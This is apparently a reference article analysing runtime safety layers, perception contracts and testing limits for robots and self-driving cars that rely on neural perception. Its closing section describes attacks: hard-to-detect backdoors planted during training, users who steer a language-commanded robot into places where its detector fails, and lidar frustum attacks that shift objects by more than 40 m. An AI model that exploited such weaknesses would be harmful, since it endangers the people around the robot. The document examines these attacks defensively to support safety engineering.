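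With wind, a full load and two failed engines, the taxi could decelerate at only 1.34 m/s². Its controller keeps estimating the deceleration it can currently achieve, and the safety layer uses the lowest recent estimate instead of always assuming 1.34 m/s². In a light simulated wind, this estimate was about 4.25 m/s², which allowed a higher speed limit and cut the time for a 100 m descent by 34%. There were no collisions in any of the simulations. They had no mission layer and treated every obstacle the safety layer detected as one that a mission layer had missed.

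The faster descent weakens the guarantee because the taxi's stopping distance can more than triple if two engines fail while it is descending at the limit. The safety layer lowers the limit at once, but until the taxi has slowed down, it may be unable to stop within the detection range. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this temporary unsafe state and leave it to future work.

### Letting the two layers cooperate

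In a car, Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, which ends the journey if the mission layer never detects the obstacle. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the layers exchange information in both directions.

When the mission layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer can now return the constraints that the action violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and request a new action. The car takes the new action if it passes the check and otherwise falls back to braking. The proof considers three cases: the original action passed, the revised action passed, or the car used the fallback. It assumes that the check never passes an action that violates the constraints. It also assumes that the car starts in a set of states where a safe fallback always exists and keeps the car in that set.

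This proves that each action satisfies the constraints in the current state, but not that a whole drive is safe, because only the fallback is assumed to keep the car in states where a fallback exists. The constraints must also require every accepted action to keep the car in those states, as the general Simplex switching rule does. Replanning takes time, so the safety layer has to request a new plan early enough that the car can still brake if none arrives.

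Information may also flow from the neural networks to the safety layer, although safety engineers normally prohibit this. Lane boundaries are the main example. Perception Simplex may brake for a parked car in the next lane because it has no lane information. Synergistic Simplex uses the mission layer's lane detection to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest.

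To decide which learned outputs the safety layer may use, Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of the software's functions. An arrow from one function to another means a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. A function is *independent* of the mission layer's obstacle detector if no path of arrows connects them in either direction, *upstream* if a path leads from the function to the detector, and *downstream* if a path leads from the detector to the function.

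They treat lane detection as independent. As long as lane detection is correct, the safety layer still prevents any harm from a missed obstacle, so the guarantee is unchanged. If both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, the risk depends on three probabilities. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault makes the car's final decision faulty, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault disables the safety layer. The last column gives an example with f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

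| Design | Risk when both detectors fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission layer alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

With these values the risk nearly triples, though Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design claims to be safe in this case. If the mission layer misses a parked car and the lane detector wrongly places it in the next lane, Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

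An upstream function might be a filter that cleans up lidar readings before the obstacle detector receives them. If the filter deletes a person and the safety layer uses the filtered readings, both layers miss the person. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit the safety layer from using upstream outputs. They also exclude downstream outputs, such as the planner's intended route, because these could create feedback loops over time, which their analysis does not cover.

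The case for independence is weaker than the theorem suggests, because two functions with no path between them can still fail from the same cause, as when low sun blinds both. In the tests, one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera images and lidar readings. A fault in the network's early processing could therefore reach the safety layer through the lane boundaries, the kind of route that the ban on upstream outputs is meant to close. The theorem covers only cases where lane detection is correct, which excludes this problem. Both layers also use lidar, and the researchers assume that no sensor fails.

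The use of lane boundaries was tested in the driving simulator CARLA, with a parked obstacle that the mission layer had missed. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission layer alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
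| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane boundaries only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. Completing seven routes instead of one is a large gain, although ten runs is a small sample. The result for Perception Simplex also shows that needless braking can be a much bigger problem than the earlier drive past a parked vehicle suggested. The researchers assumed correct lane detection throughout, so the tests measure the benefit of using lane boundaries but not the effect of detecting them incorrectly.

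TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so the researchers tested replanning in nuPlan, a different simulator. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the car entered the braking zone. The researchers have not yet tested the two kinds of exchange together.

### Which robot rules can a safety layer check this way?

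A safety layer of this kind can enforce a rule if the robot can obey the rule while treating all solid objects alike. Examples are "Do not drive into anything" and a speed limit near obstacles. A rule to stay out of a fixed area needs only a correct map and a reliable estimate of the robot's position, with no object detection. "Do not drive down the stairs" also depends only on geometry, but the detectability model covers only objects that rise above the ground, so drops would need a separate analysis.

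Small indoor robots may have to decide whether to stop for a person who is inside the lidar's blind zone, a problem that cars mostly avoid. The braking robot at 1.5 m/s has to decide when the person is about a metre away. If its lidar is 0.5 m above the floor and the lowest beam points 15 degrees downwards, that beam reaches the floor 1.9 m away, so no beam hits the floor in front of the person. The algorithm may well still detect the person, but the proof no longer applies. A lower sensor or a steeper beam would shrink the blind zone.

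Designers can sometimes replace a rule about people with a stricter rule about all objects. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide must stay 1 m away from people. If it stays 1 m away from every object, it obeys the rule without having to recognise people, but it needs passages 2.5 m wide and cannot go through an ordinary door. If the rule can be a speed limit instead, applying it to all objects restricts the robot much less, because it can still drive slowly through the doorway.

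This approach only partly covers RoboGuard's rule against physical harm. Depth clustering could help stop the robot from driving into someone, but it cannot identify a weapon in the robot's gripper. Privacy depends on what the robot records and where, which has little to do with obstacles. A robot that has to open doors or lift boxes must be allowed to touch them, so its safety layer has to distinguish a box from a person standing next to it.

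## What would a perception contract for a language-model robot's plan checker say?

A safety layer that treats all solid objects alike cannot enforce the rule "never enter a region containing a person". A plan checker such as RoboGuard can enforce it, but only if its world model contains statements such as "a person is in region 2". Published perception contracts mostly bound numbers, such as a car's offset from the centre of its lane. A bound like "within 0.4 m" does not directly apply to a statement that is either true or false, so a contract for such statements has to specify which false ones the checker can tolerate.

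### The nearest published work

*A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) points out that symbolic planners typically assume an accurate symbolic state is available. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) gets this state from a graph built from colour and depth images. The fact `on(a, b)` holds if the centre of object a lies above the surface of object b, within a threshold. Near the threshold, an error of a centimetre can make a true fact appear false.

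Searches limited to the preprint archive arXiv in October 2026 found no perception contract for a graph of regions and objects. One may exist elsewhere.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing method, which works on grid maps. The robot has to reach a goal while keeping a different distance from each kind of object, for example 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars. A mapping program gives every cell of the grid a probability for each label. Because these probabilities are unreliable, the method calibrates them with conformal prediction. Each calibration environment's score is its worst error, which is the largest value, over all cells, times and paths, of 1 minus the probability of the correct label. In a new environment, each cell's label set contains every label with a probability of at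 least 1 − ŝ, where ŝ is a suitable quantile of these scores.

Suppose ŝ is 0.95 and a cell is a tree with probability 0.90, a car with probability 0.08 and free space with probability 0.02. The label set contains "tree" and "car", and the planner assumes the label that requires more distance, so the robot stays 3 m away. With the chosen probability, every label set in a new environment contains the true label. If the sets are so large that no safe path exists, the robot explores until they shrink.

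This is very close to a perception contract for labels. It covers a person whom the mapper labels as a coat stand, but not a person for whom the depth sensor returns no reading, because the method assumes that any cell in range without a reading is free space. It also assumes that objects don't move and that the robot knows its own position.

A perception contract has to compare a detector's output with ground truth, unlike formal requirements on the output alone. One such requirement, in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), is that when a pedestrian is detected with a probability above 0.8, that probability must not fall below 0.7 for the next second. This can expose a detector that loses track of people, but a detector that never finds anyone passes, because no pedestrian ever reaches 0.8.

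### A contract for one rule

The contract below is this reference's illustration, not a published result. The rule is "never enter a region containing a person". Regions are areas that together cover the floor, unlike SPINE's regions, which are points where the robot can stand. Just before the robot enters a region, the checker looks up that region in the graph and refuses entry if the graph lists a person there.

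| Perception error | Effect on the checker | Dangerous for this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The graph omits a person in region 2 | Allows entry to region 2 | Yes |
| The graph places that person in region 3 | Allows entry to region 2, blocks region 3 | Yes |
| The graph labels that person as a mannequin | Allows entry to region 2 | Yes |
| The graph lists a person in region 2 who doesn't exist | Blocks region 2 needlessly | No |
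| The graph lists one person in region 2 twice | Blocks region 2, correctly | No |

The duplicate is a realistic case. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) describes a robot whose scene graph should contain one node for each relevant object but is not guaranteed to. One node in the right region satisfies our rule, however many others there are.

Let P(r, t) mean that a person is in region r at time t, and let Q(r, t) mean that the graph lists a person as possibly in r at that time. The contract is

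P(r, t) ⟹ Q(r, t) for every region r and time t.

The contract requires that, for every real person in region r, the graph lists a person possibly in r. It is one-sided because it limits omissions but not invented people.

The proof uses the invariant "every region the robot has entered so far had nobody in it at the moment of entry". This holds at the start, before the robot has entered any region. Suppose it holds up to some point, and the robot then enters region r at time t. The checker allowed this, so Q(r, t) is false. Under the contract, Q(r, t) is true whenever a person is in r at time t, so nobody is in r at that time and the invariant still holds. So no plan the checker lets the robot carry out can break the rule.

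In the notation of Miao and colleagues, M(x) is the set of graphs that flag every region occupied in the true state x. The preimage of a graph is the set of true states in which every person is in a flagged region, so the robot can safely enter an unflagged region in any of those states.

The proof is short because it leaves most of the work to its premises:

- *Route.* The checker tests every region the robot passes through, not just the destination that a command such as `goto` names.
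- *Position.* The robot knows which region it is about to enter. Otherwise, the checker may look up region 3 while the robot drives into region 2.
- *Timing.* The graph is still right when the robot enters. If two seconds pass between the check and the entry, someone walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 3 m, so the mapper has to flag every region within 3 m of a person.
- *Control.* The robot can stop before the boundary if the checker refuses.
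- *Conformance.* The mapper really does flag every occupied region.

The rule also doesn't cover a person who walks into a region where the robot already is, so the designer still needs a rule about stopping near people.

A numerical bound can establish part of the conformance premise. Suppose perception places every person it detects within 0.4 m of their true position. The mapper can then list the person in every region within 0.4 m of the estimate. Someone standing near the boundary between regions 2 and 3 may be listed in both, but never only in the wrong one. This reduces the problem of wrong-region errors to establishing a distance bound, for which tested methods exist. The bound does not cover people the detector misses.

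The contract is also stricter than the rule requires. Missing a person three rooms away does no harm if the detector finds them before the robot reaches their door. The contract only needs to hold for the region the robot is about to enter, so designers can test the detector at doorway range. They still have to consider what the robot can't see from there, such as a person behind a desk.

### When the robot has a duty to act

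Suppose a user reports an accident, and the rule is "go to the injured person". The robot should stop just outside the person's region to avoid a conflict with the first rule. The checker accepts any plan that ends next to a region where the graph lists an injured person.

If perception falsely reports an injured person in region 5, the checker accepts a plan to go there, while the real casualty in region 2 gets no help. If perception misses the casualty, the checker accepts no plan as fulfilling the duty, and the robot has to keep searching. The false report is now the error that makes the checker accept a wrong plan, so the contract needs the opposite implication: if the graph lists an injured person in r, there is one in r.

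In general, the direction depends on how the fact enters the checker's condition for accepting a plan. If the plan is acceptable only when the fact is false, perception may report the fact too often but not too rarely. If the plan is acceptable only when the fact is true, the reverse holds. A graph can serve both kinds of rule by keeping two lists for each kind of fact, one of certain cases C and one of possible cases Q:

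C(r, t) ⟹ P(r, t) ⟹ Q(r, t).

Prohibitions use the possible cases and duties use the certain ones.

The reversal affects only which plans the checker wrongly accepts. A missed casualty still causes delay, and if the rule sets a deadline, the delay alone can violate it. The contract also doesn't make the robot find anyone. A graph that lists nobody as certain and somebody as possible everywhere satisfies both implications, but it keeps the robot from ever moving.

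Some rules can be broken by either a missed detection or a false alarm. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, study a car that must stop before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. They combine the detector's confusion matrix with the controller to compute the probability that the car obeys its LTL rules. They conclude that maximising recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, is not always the best way to satisfy the formal requirements, although designers of safety-critical systems typically try to do so.

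That conclusion is correct, but it could mislead a designer. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 10% of cases and the car decides on a single reading. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases breaks the combined rule 9.1% of the time. A detector that misses 3% and raises false alarms in 1% breaks it only 1.2% of the time, although it fails to stop for three times as many pedestrians. The combined probability gives a needless stop the same weight as driving past a pedestrian, whereas separate one-sided contracts cover each error on its own.

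### Handling "unknown"

A region has the value "unknown" if it is on the list of possible cases but not on the list of certain ones, or if the sensors have not covered it recently. RoboGuard's graph has no "unknown" value, so the checker treats a room the robot has never seen as if nobody were there.

A cautious checker refuses entry to an unknown region and does not count an unknown casualty as found. Besanson (2026), in *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority*, analyses the same policy for software agents that need permission to act. A model reads a document and scores, for example, whether it records an approval. Fitted thresholds turn the score into true, false or unknown, and unknown leads to refusal. If eᵢ is the probability that the system accepts a wrong value for input i, and uᵢ the probability that the input is unknown, then

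probability of a wrong permission ≤ Σ eᵢ,
probability of any wrong decision ≤ Σ (eᵢ + uᵢ).

These bounds hold even if the errors depend on one another. "Unknown" appears only in the second bound, so it can block useful actions but never causes a wrong permission.

In one of Besanson's tests of this policy, a language model's readings of the noisiest documents wrongly turned 103 of 700 decisions into refusals and none into permissions. Across the whole study, 13 of 21,000 decisions wrongly became permissions, all from three documents that contradicted themselves. The policy gives no protection when a model assigns a high score to a wrong value.

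A robot that refuses every unknown region needs some way to find out more, such as looking in from the doorway. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, include such a step in a planner for a simulated robot arm that stacks objects. A network gives each relation a confidence, and the planner adds an action such as `look_closer` when the confidence is too low. They report that this raised success rates by 4.7% to 10%. Their theoretical guarantee covers whether planning converges on the goal, not whether the plan obeys a safety rule, and it depends on well-calibrated confidences.

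Wu and Yu chose a separate threshold for each relation, which raised the overall F1 score from 0.28 to 0.68. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of reports that are correct, and its maximum is 1. F1 is a reasonable target for stacking blocks, but for "nobody is in region 2", a designer should accept many false alarms to reduce misses.

### How rare do misses have to be?

Suppose the detector misses 2% of people. Call it an encounter when the robot is about to enter an occupied region. If misses are independent, the probability of at least one in 200 encounters is

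1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The average is four misses. To keep the probability of any miss below 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent test encounters without a miss. Completing 150 encounters without a miss shows only that the rate is below about 2%, the same limit that Besanson computes for 150 documents read without error.

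The proof's conclusion therefore becomes a probability. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) likewise concludes that, for temporal logic in general, either the specification or the guarantee has to be probabilistic if perception noise is random.

However, misses are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster, as errors in low sun did on the taxiway. If the detector misses everybody on the 2% of shifts with bad light and nobody on the others, most shifts have no misses, but a bad shift with 200 encounters has 200 misses. The detector might also consistently miss the same 2% of people, for example those who use a wheelchair. In a building where 100 people work, two of them would then be in danger every day, and the average miss rate would not show this.

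Correlation also determines whether looking twice helps. If two looks fail independently, the miss rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, and the probability of a miss in 200 encounters falls to about 8%. If the person is lying behind a desk, a second look from the same doorway fails for the same reason as the first, so moving to another viewpoint should help more.

Adding a second sensor raises the same problem, as an exact example from Besanson shows. Suppose a system permits an action only if two readings are both favourable. In a case where both should be unfavourable, one wrong reading does no harm, so a test that introduces one error at a time reveals no danger. But if the errors always occur together, with probability q, the system wrongly permits the action with probability q. A camera and a lidar that miss the same people would fail this way.

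### Guardrails, embeddings and learned predicates

Three proposals from 2026 offer parts of a solution. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for safety checks that are separate from the robot's main models. A monitoring layer estimates risks. A "decision gate" then rejects inappropriate plans, and an "action gate" limits motion commands. The two gates catch different mistakes, because a collision filter can't detect when the setting makes handing over a knife dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

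In Kim and colleagues' main example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule in the decision gate would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. They propose that the action gate reroute the robot and keep it 1.0 m from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 m. The gate would also have to add a margin for perception error, as the braking robot's checker does.

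The paper reports no measurements, and its argument includes no bound on perception error. Kim and colleagues base safety on the fact that no command can bypass the gates. But a plan can pass every gate and still be dangerous if the child is missing from the map. They do recognise the related risk that guardrails and robots built on similar models may fail together, and they call for ways to measure this dependence. They also propose that monitors pass on sets of possible positions instead of a single risk score. A perception contract could specify what those sets must contain.

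Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that a group including some of RoboGuard's developers similarly calls for checks at several stages. As with SOTER's modules, if the checks shared one map and a person was missing from it, they would all fail to account for that person.

Temporal logic over embeddings does not need a graph. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) start from an image's *embedding*, the vector of numbers that a pretrained network computes from it. Similar scenes tend to have embeddings close together. A statement such as "the robot is near the obstacle" counts as true if the current embedding is within a distance ε of a reference image's embedding. The usual temporal operators then combine such statements into rules.

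Conformal prediction is one way to choose ε. For each calibration run, the researchers record the embedding's largest distance from the reference while the statement is true. With 40 runs and a target of 90%, ε is the 37th smallest of these distances. They state in Theorem 1 that, with at least 90% probability, the monitor detects every moment in a new run when the statement is true, assuming the new run is statistically like the calibration runs.

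Here the guarantee does use a bound on perception errors, and in the direction that a prohibition needs. The guarantee also covers a whole run, so there is no need to add up the risk of each image. But the theorem guarantees only an alarm, not a safe response to it. If the alarm makes the robot stop or turn back, later runs may no longer resemble the calibration runs, which is also a problem for shields.

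In a simulated driving task, the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the zone that the car had to avoid, its recall was 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 achieved with a threshold chosen for the best F1 score. The safety-oriented threshold is therefore not always the more sensitive one. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to whole runs instead of single images. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model.

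The third proposal keeps symbolic rules and learns the facts they use. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NEUPRO, a system in which experts write rules such as "it is unsafe to hold a sharp object close to a person". GroundingDINO, the detector SPINE also uses, finds the objects, and a small network gives each fact a value between 0 and 1. The system multiplies these values where a rule joins facts with "and". If "the robot is holding scissors" has the value 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" has 0.8, the scene is unsafe to degree 0.72. Because every step is differentiable, the network can learn the individual facts from labels that only record whether a scene obeys the rule.

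NEUPRO judged 92% of scenes correctly across all its tasks, compared with 55% for the better of two vision-language models. Ye and colleagues tested the accuracy of individual predicates on five images each. Even a perfect result on five independent images is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Accuracy also counts a missed hazard and a false alarm equally, so it can't replace the miss rate that a one-sided contract needs. Ye and colleagues don't include an error bound in any guarantee. They acknowledge that NEUPRO has no information about an object that GroundingDINO fails to detect, so an undetected person is as much of a problem for NEUPRO as for RoboGuard.

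### Robots without a symbolic state

Some robots have no graph and no written plan. A *vision-language-action model* such as OpenVLA turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands, so a contract has no perceived state to constrain and a checker has no list of `goto` calls to read.

The illustrative contract can still apply if the checker has its own perception, because the proof doesn't depend on how the planner works. A separate mapper flags the regions where people may be, and an action gate stops the robot before any motion command takes it into one. The contract then covers only this mapper, not what the main model perceives. The drawback is that the gate detects a dangerous plan only when the robot is already close to the boundary, whereas a plan checker could have rejected the errand before the robot picked up the hot pan.

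Embedding monitors are the other option, since they need only images and reference examples. They can raise an alarm when a scene resembles a known hazard. But enforcing the region rule also requires determining which region the person is in, and similarity to a reference image does not directly give a location.

A different response is to abandon fixed facts altogether. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* criticises the usual handover from perception to planning for discarding graded uncertainty and preventing planning from correcting perception errors. It instead uses the planning objective to adjust the perception network during training. The lists of possible and certain cases answer part of this criticism by preserving some uncertainty in a form that a checker can use. Training perception through the planner may well improve it, but a measured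 miss rate applies only to the network that the engineers tested, so they would have to test conformance again after each adjustment.

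## Can neural perception ever meet a symbolic checker's assumptions?

The proof that a robot follows the rule "never enter a region containing a person" is short, and its hardest premise to establish is that the mapper flags every occupied region. There are four arguments that a neural network can never meet such a premise. Nobody can specify what a person looks like, no test is large enough, a network's symbols may not mean what their names suggest, and conditions change, sometimes because an attacker changes them. Each is partly right. Together they make a proof about real camera images very unlikely, but strong evidence is still possible for some assumptions in some places.

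### What does a pedestrian look like?

To prove a program correct, engineers need a formula for what it should do. For a sorting program, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. For a pedestrian detector, the formula would have to be true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can write it. Anyone who could write it as a program would have a perfect detector and wouldn't need the network. Using a second network as the specification doesn't help, because a proof would then show only that the two networks agree. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia et al., 2018) discusses this difficulty and what engineers can specify instead.

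Astorga and colleagues accept this argument, so their perception contracts specify tolerable errors instead. The contract for the region rule, P(r, t) ⟹ Q(r, t), refers to people, regions and graph entries, but not pixels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that engineers can formalise safety for a self-driving car as a whole even when they cannot formalise correct object detection.

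This answer defends the requirement, but it doesn't show that a perception system can be proved to meet it. Testers can check whether somebody is in region 2 by walking in and looking, so they can test conformance without defining what people look like. A proof would still have to cover every image the camera could take in each state, and the image models used in place of the camera have not been proved to match it.

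The word "person" is also vague, since it may or may not include somebody behind frosted glass or a face on a video screen. A one-sided contract reduces this problem, because the designer can count every doubtful case as a person and accept some needless refusals.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. NP-completeness is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because Gurobi, the program that searches for counterexamples to perception contracts, often takes only seconds to solve problems that are at least as hard in the worst case.

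### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a detector misses a person with probability p in each encounter, independently of the others. The probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n encounters pass without a miss, the miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, testers need three million encounters without a miss, or about 4.7 million if they see a single miss. A robot that meets 200 people a day would take 41 years to complete three million encounters. A hundred robots would take five months, but testers would have to restart the count whenever someone updated the network.

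If a vehicle drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is at most three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues give this example but conclude that the rate is "probably" below one per million miles. That claims too much, because a vehicle with exactly that rate would complete the drive without a failure 37% of the time.

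Testing software against the strictest targets would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If we start with all failure rates equally plausible and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

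A designer can respond by requiring less of perception. Suppose the robot may wrongly enter an occupied region at most once in a million entries, and that a person is in the region for one entry in a hundred. The detector may then miss one person in 10,000, and testers can show this with 30,000 staged encounters. That is a large but feasible project in a single building with steady lighting. Staging realistic encounters is also easier in such a narrow setting, though the result doesn't carry over to other buildings.

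Another response is to use two sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both would miss the same person only one time in a million. Testing each sensor separately would take only about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

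Butler and Finelli rejected this approach because experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. If the two sensors fail independently, the lidar misses only one in 1,000 of the people the camera misses. To show this, testers need 3,000 camera misses, all caught by the lidar. At one camera miss per 1,000 encounters, that takes three million encounters, as many as testing both sensors together.

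Testers can still get a useful limit from less data. If the lidar catches all of 300 people whom the camera missed, it probably misses at most 1% of such people, so the sensors both miss at most about one person in 100,000. The rate would be one in 1,000 for the camera alone and one in a million if the sensors failed independently. Testers can collect camera misses faster by working in low sun or fog, but the 1% limit then applies only to misses in those conditions.

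### When a symbol means something else

A network can also give the right answers while its symbols mean the wrong things. Researchers call this problem a *reasoning shortcut*. It arises when a network extracts symbols from an image, fixed rules turn the symbols into a decision, and the training data label only the decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the problem.

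Their main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The training labels show only whether the car should have stopped. The network may therefore learn to turn on the symbol `red_light` whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, and never turn on `pedestrian`. The car still stops every time it should, so neither training accuracy nor accuracy on similar test images reveals the mistake. If engineers later add an emergency rule that lets the car go when there is no pedestrian, the mistake becomes dangerous. When somebody steps onto the road in an emergency, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

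A formal checker would not catch this. It could correctly prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the symbol still wouldn't track pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues make this point about verification tools in general.

There are four true situations: neither a pedestrian nor a red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. The network has to output "neither" in the first, since otherwise the car would stop for nothing. In each of the other three, it can output any of the three combinations that make the car stop, so the training allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign symbols to situations. All 27 produce perfect decisions, but only one identifies every situation correctly.

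Marconato and colleagues trace the problem to four factors: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the kinds of function that the network can learn, and the training objective. Most remedies change one of these. The effect of three of them on the car is easy to work out:

- *Concept supervision* adds labels for the symbols themselves. If the labels cover all four situations, only the correct assignment remains.
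- *Multi-task learning* trains the same network on several tasks. Suppose it also has to learn when the car should stop in an emergency, which it should do exactly when there is a pedestrian. The symbol `pedestrian` then has to be right in every situation. Four assignments remain, and they differ only in what the network reports about the light when a pedestrian is present.
- *Architectural disentanglement* makes the network extract each concept separately. If the output for `red_light` can depend only on the light and the output for `pedestrian` only on pedestrians, the correct assignment is the only one left.

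The last remedy works so well here because the example assumes the separation. In a real image, the network has to identify which pixels belong to the light. Other methods accept that the meaning is ambiguous and try to make the system detect the ambiguity, for example with an ensemble of networks. A safety checker could then treat symbols on which the networks disagree as "unknown". Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding remedies that work without costly labelling is still an open problem.

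How much this matters for a robot depends on how its detector was trained. Detectors such as GroundingDINO learn from images in which people have marked and named the objects, which is a form of concept supervision. NEUPRO is more exposed, because its training labels may cover only the decision. Its rule about scissors joins two facts with "and", which leaves 27 possible assignments, the same number as if they were joined with "or".

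A conformance test would expose the car's shortcut because it compares the symbol with the ground truth, and the network would fail on the first image of a pedestrian. Reasoning shortcuts are therefore a strong argument against judging perception by the quality of its decisions, but they don't rule out a network that could pass a test of its symbols.

### When conditions change, or somebody changes them

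The sampling arguments assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, but the robot's presence can change future inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars, which would make earlier test results too optimistic. In a building, people who have learned that the robot always stops may start stepping in front of it.

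Attacks are worse than chance failures because the attacker chooses the inputs. If a detector fails on one image in a million, an attacker who can find that image and show it to the camera can make the detector fail every time. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite work showing that someone with access to training could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

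An attacker may not need to alter the images if the robot takes orders in plain English. RoboGuard protects against malicious users, and a user decides where the robot goes. A user who knows that the detector misses people in a backlit corridor can send the robot there with a harmless-looking request. A miss rate measured on ordinary errands is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate on errands an attacker chooses.

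The usual answer to attacks on images is *certified robustness*. For a given image x, a certificate proves that the network's output stays the same for every image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Such a certificate holds against every attack that stays within the limit ε. The tools are improving. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists verifiers that handle semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel, as well as simple classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues certified the correct label for 71% of photographs from the ImageNet collection, with ε = 0.5.

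That limit is very small. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With ε = 0.5, an attacker may change a single value by half its range, or all of them by about a third of a brightness step on a 255-step scale. A 20 by 20 pixel sticker can change the image by up to 35, which is 70 times the limit. The figure is also for naming the main object in a photograph, which is simpler than finding every person in a room or estimating how far away they are.

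Some attacks don't fit the definition. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, argue that certificates of this kind fail against attacks that change what a scene means. Networks that process lidar points are designed to recognise an object wherever it is, so an attacker who moves all of a car's points to another place produces a convincing car there. A common way to obtain certificates is to take random subsets of the points and combine the results, but this doesn't help because every subset shows the car in the wrong place.

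In the *frustum attack*, the attacker makes an object appear directly closer to or farther from the sensor. The camera still shows a car in the right direction, so a simple comparison of the two sensors doesn't reveal the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic report shifts of over 40 m that still left the object overlapping the camera's detection by more than 90%. The braking robot's contract allows perception to overstate a distance by 0.4 m, so such an attack could cause an error 100 times the limit.

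One proposal is to compare the relations between objects as well. A vision-language model builds a graph of relations from the camera image, such as "the van is in front of the truck", and geometric rules build another from the lidar points. In the main example, a simulated street scene, an attacker moves a van, and its relation to a nearby truck then differs between the two graphs. The check is sensible, but so far it has only been presented in a feasibility study, and an object with no neighbours has no relations to compare. It also assumes that the attacker cannot manipulate both sensors consistently.

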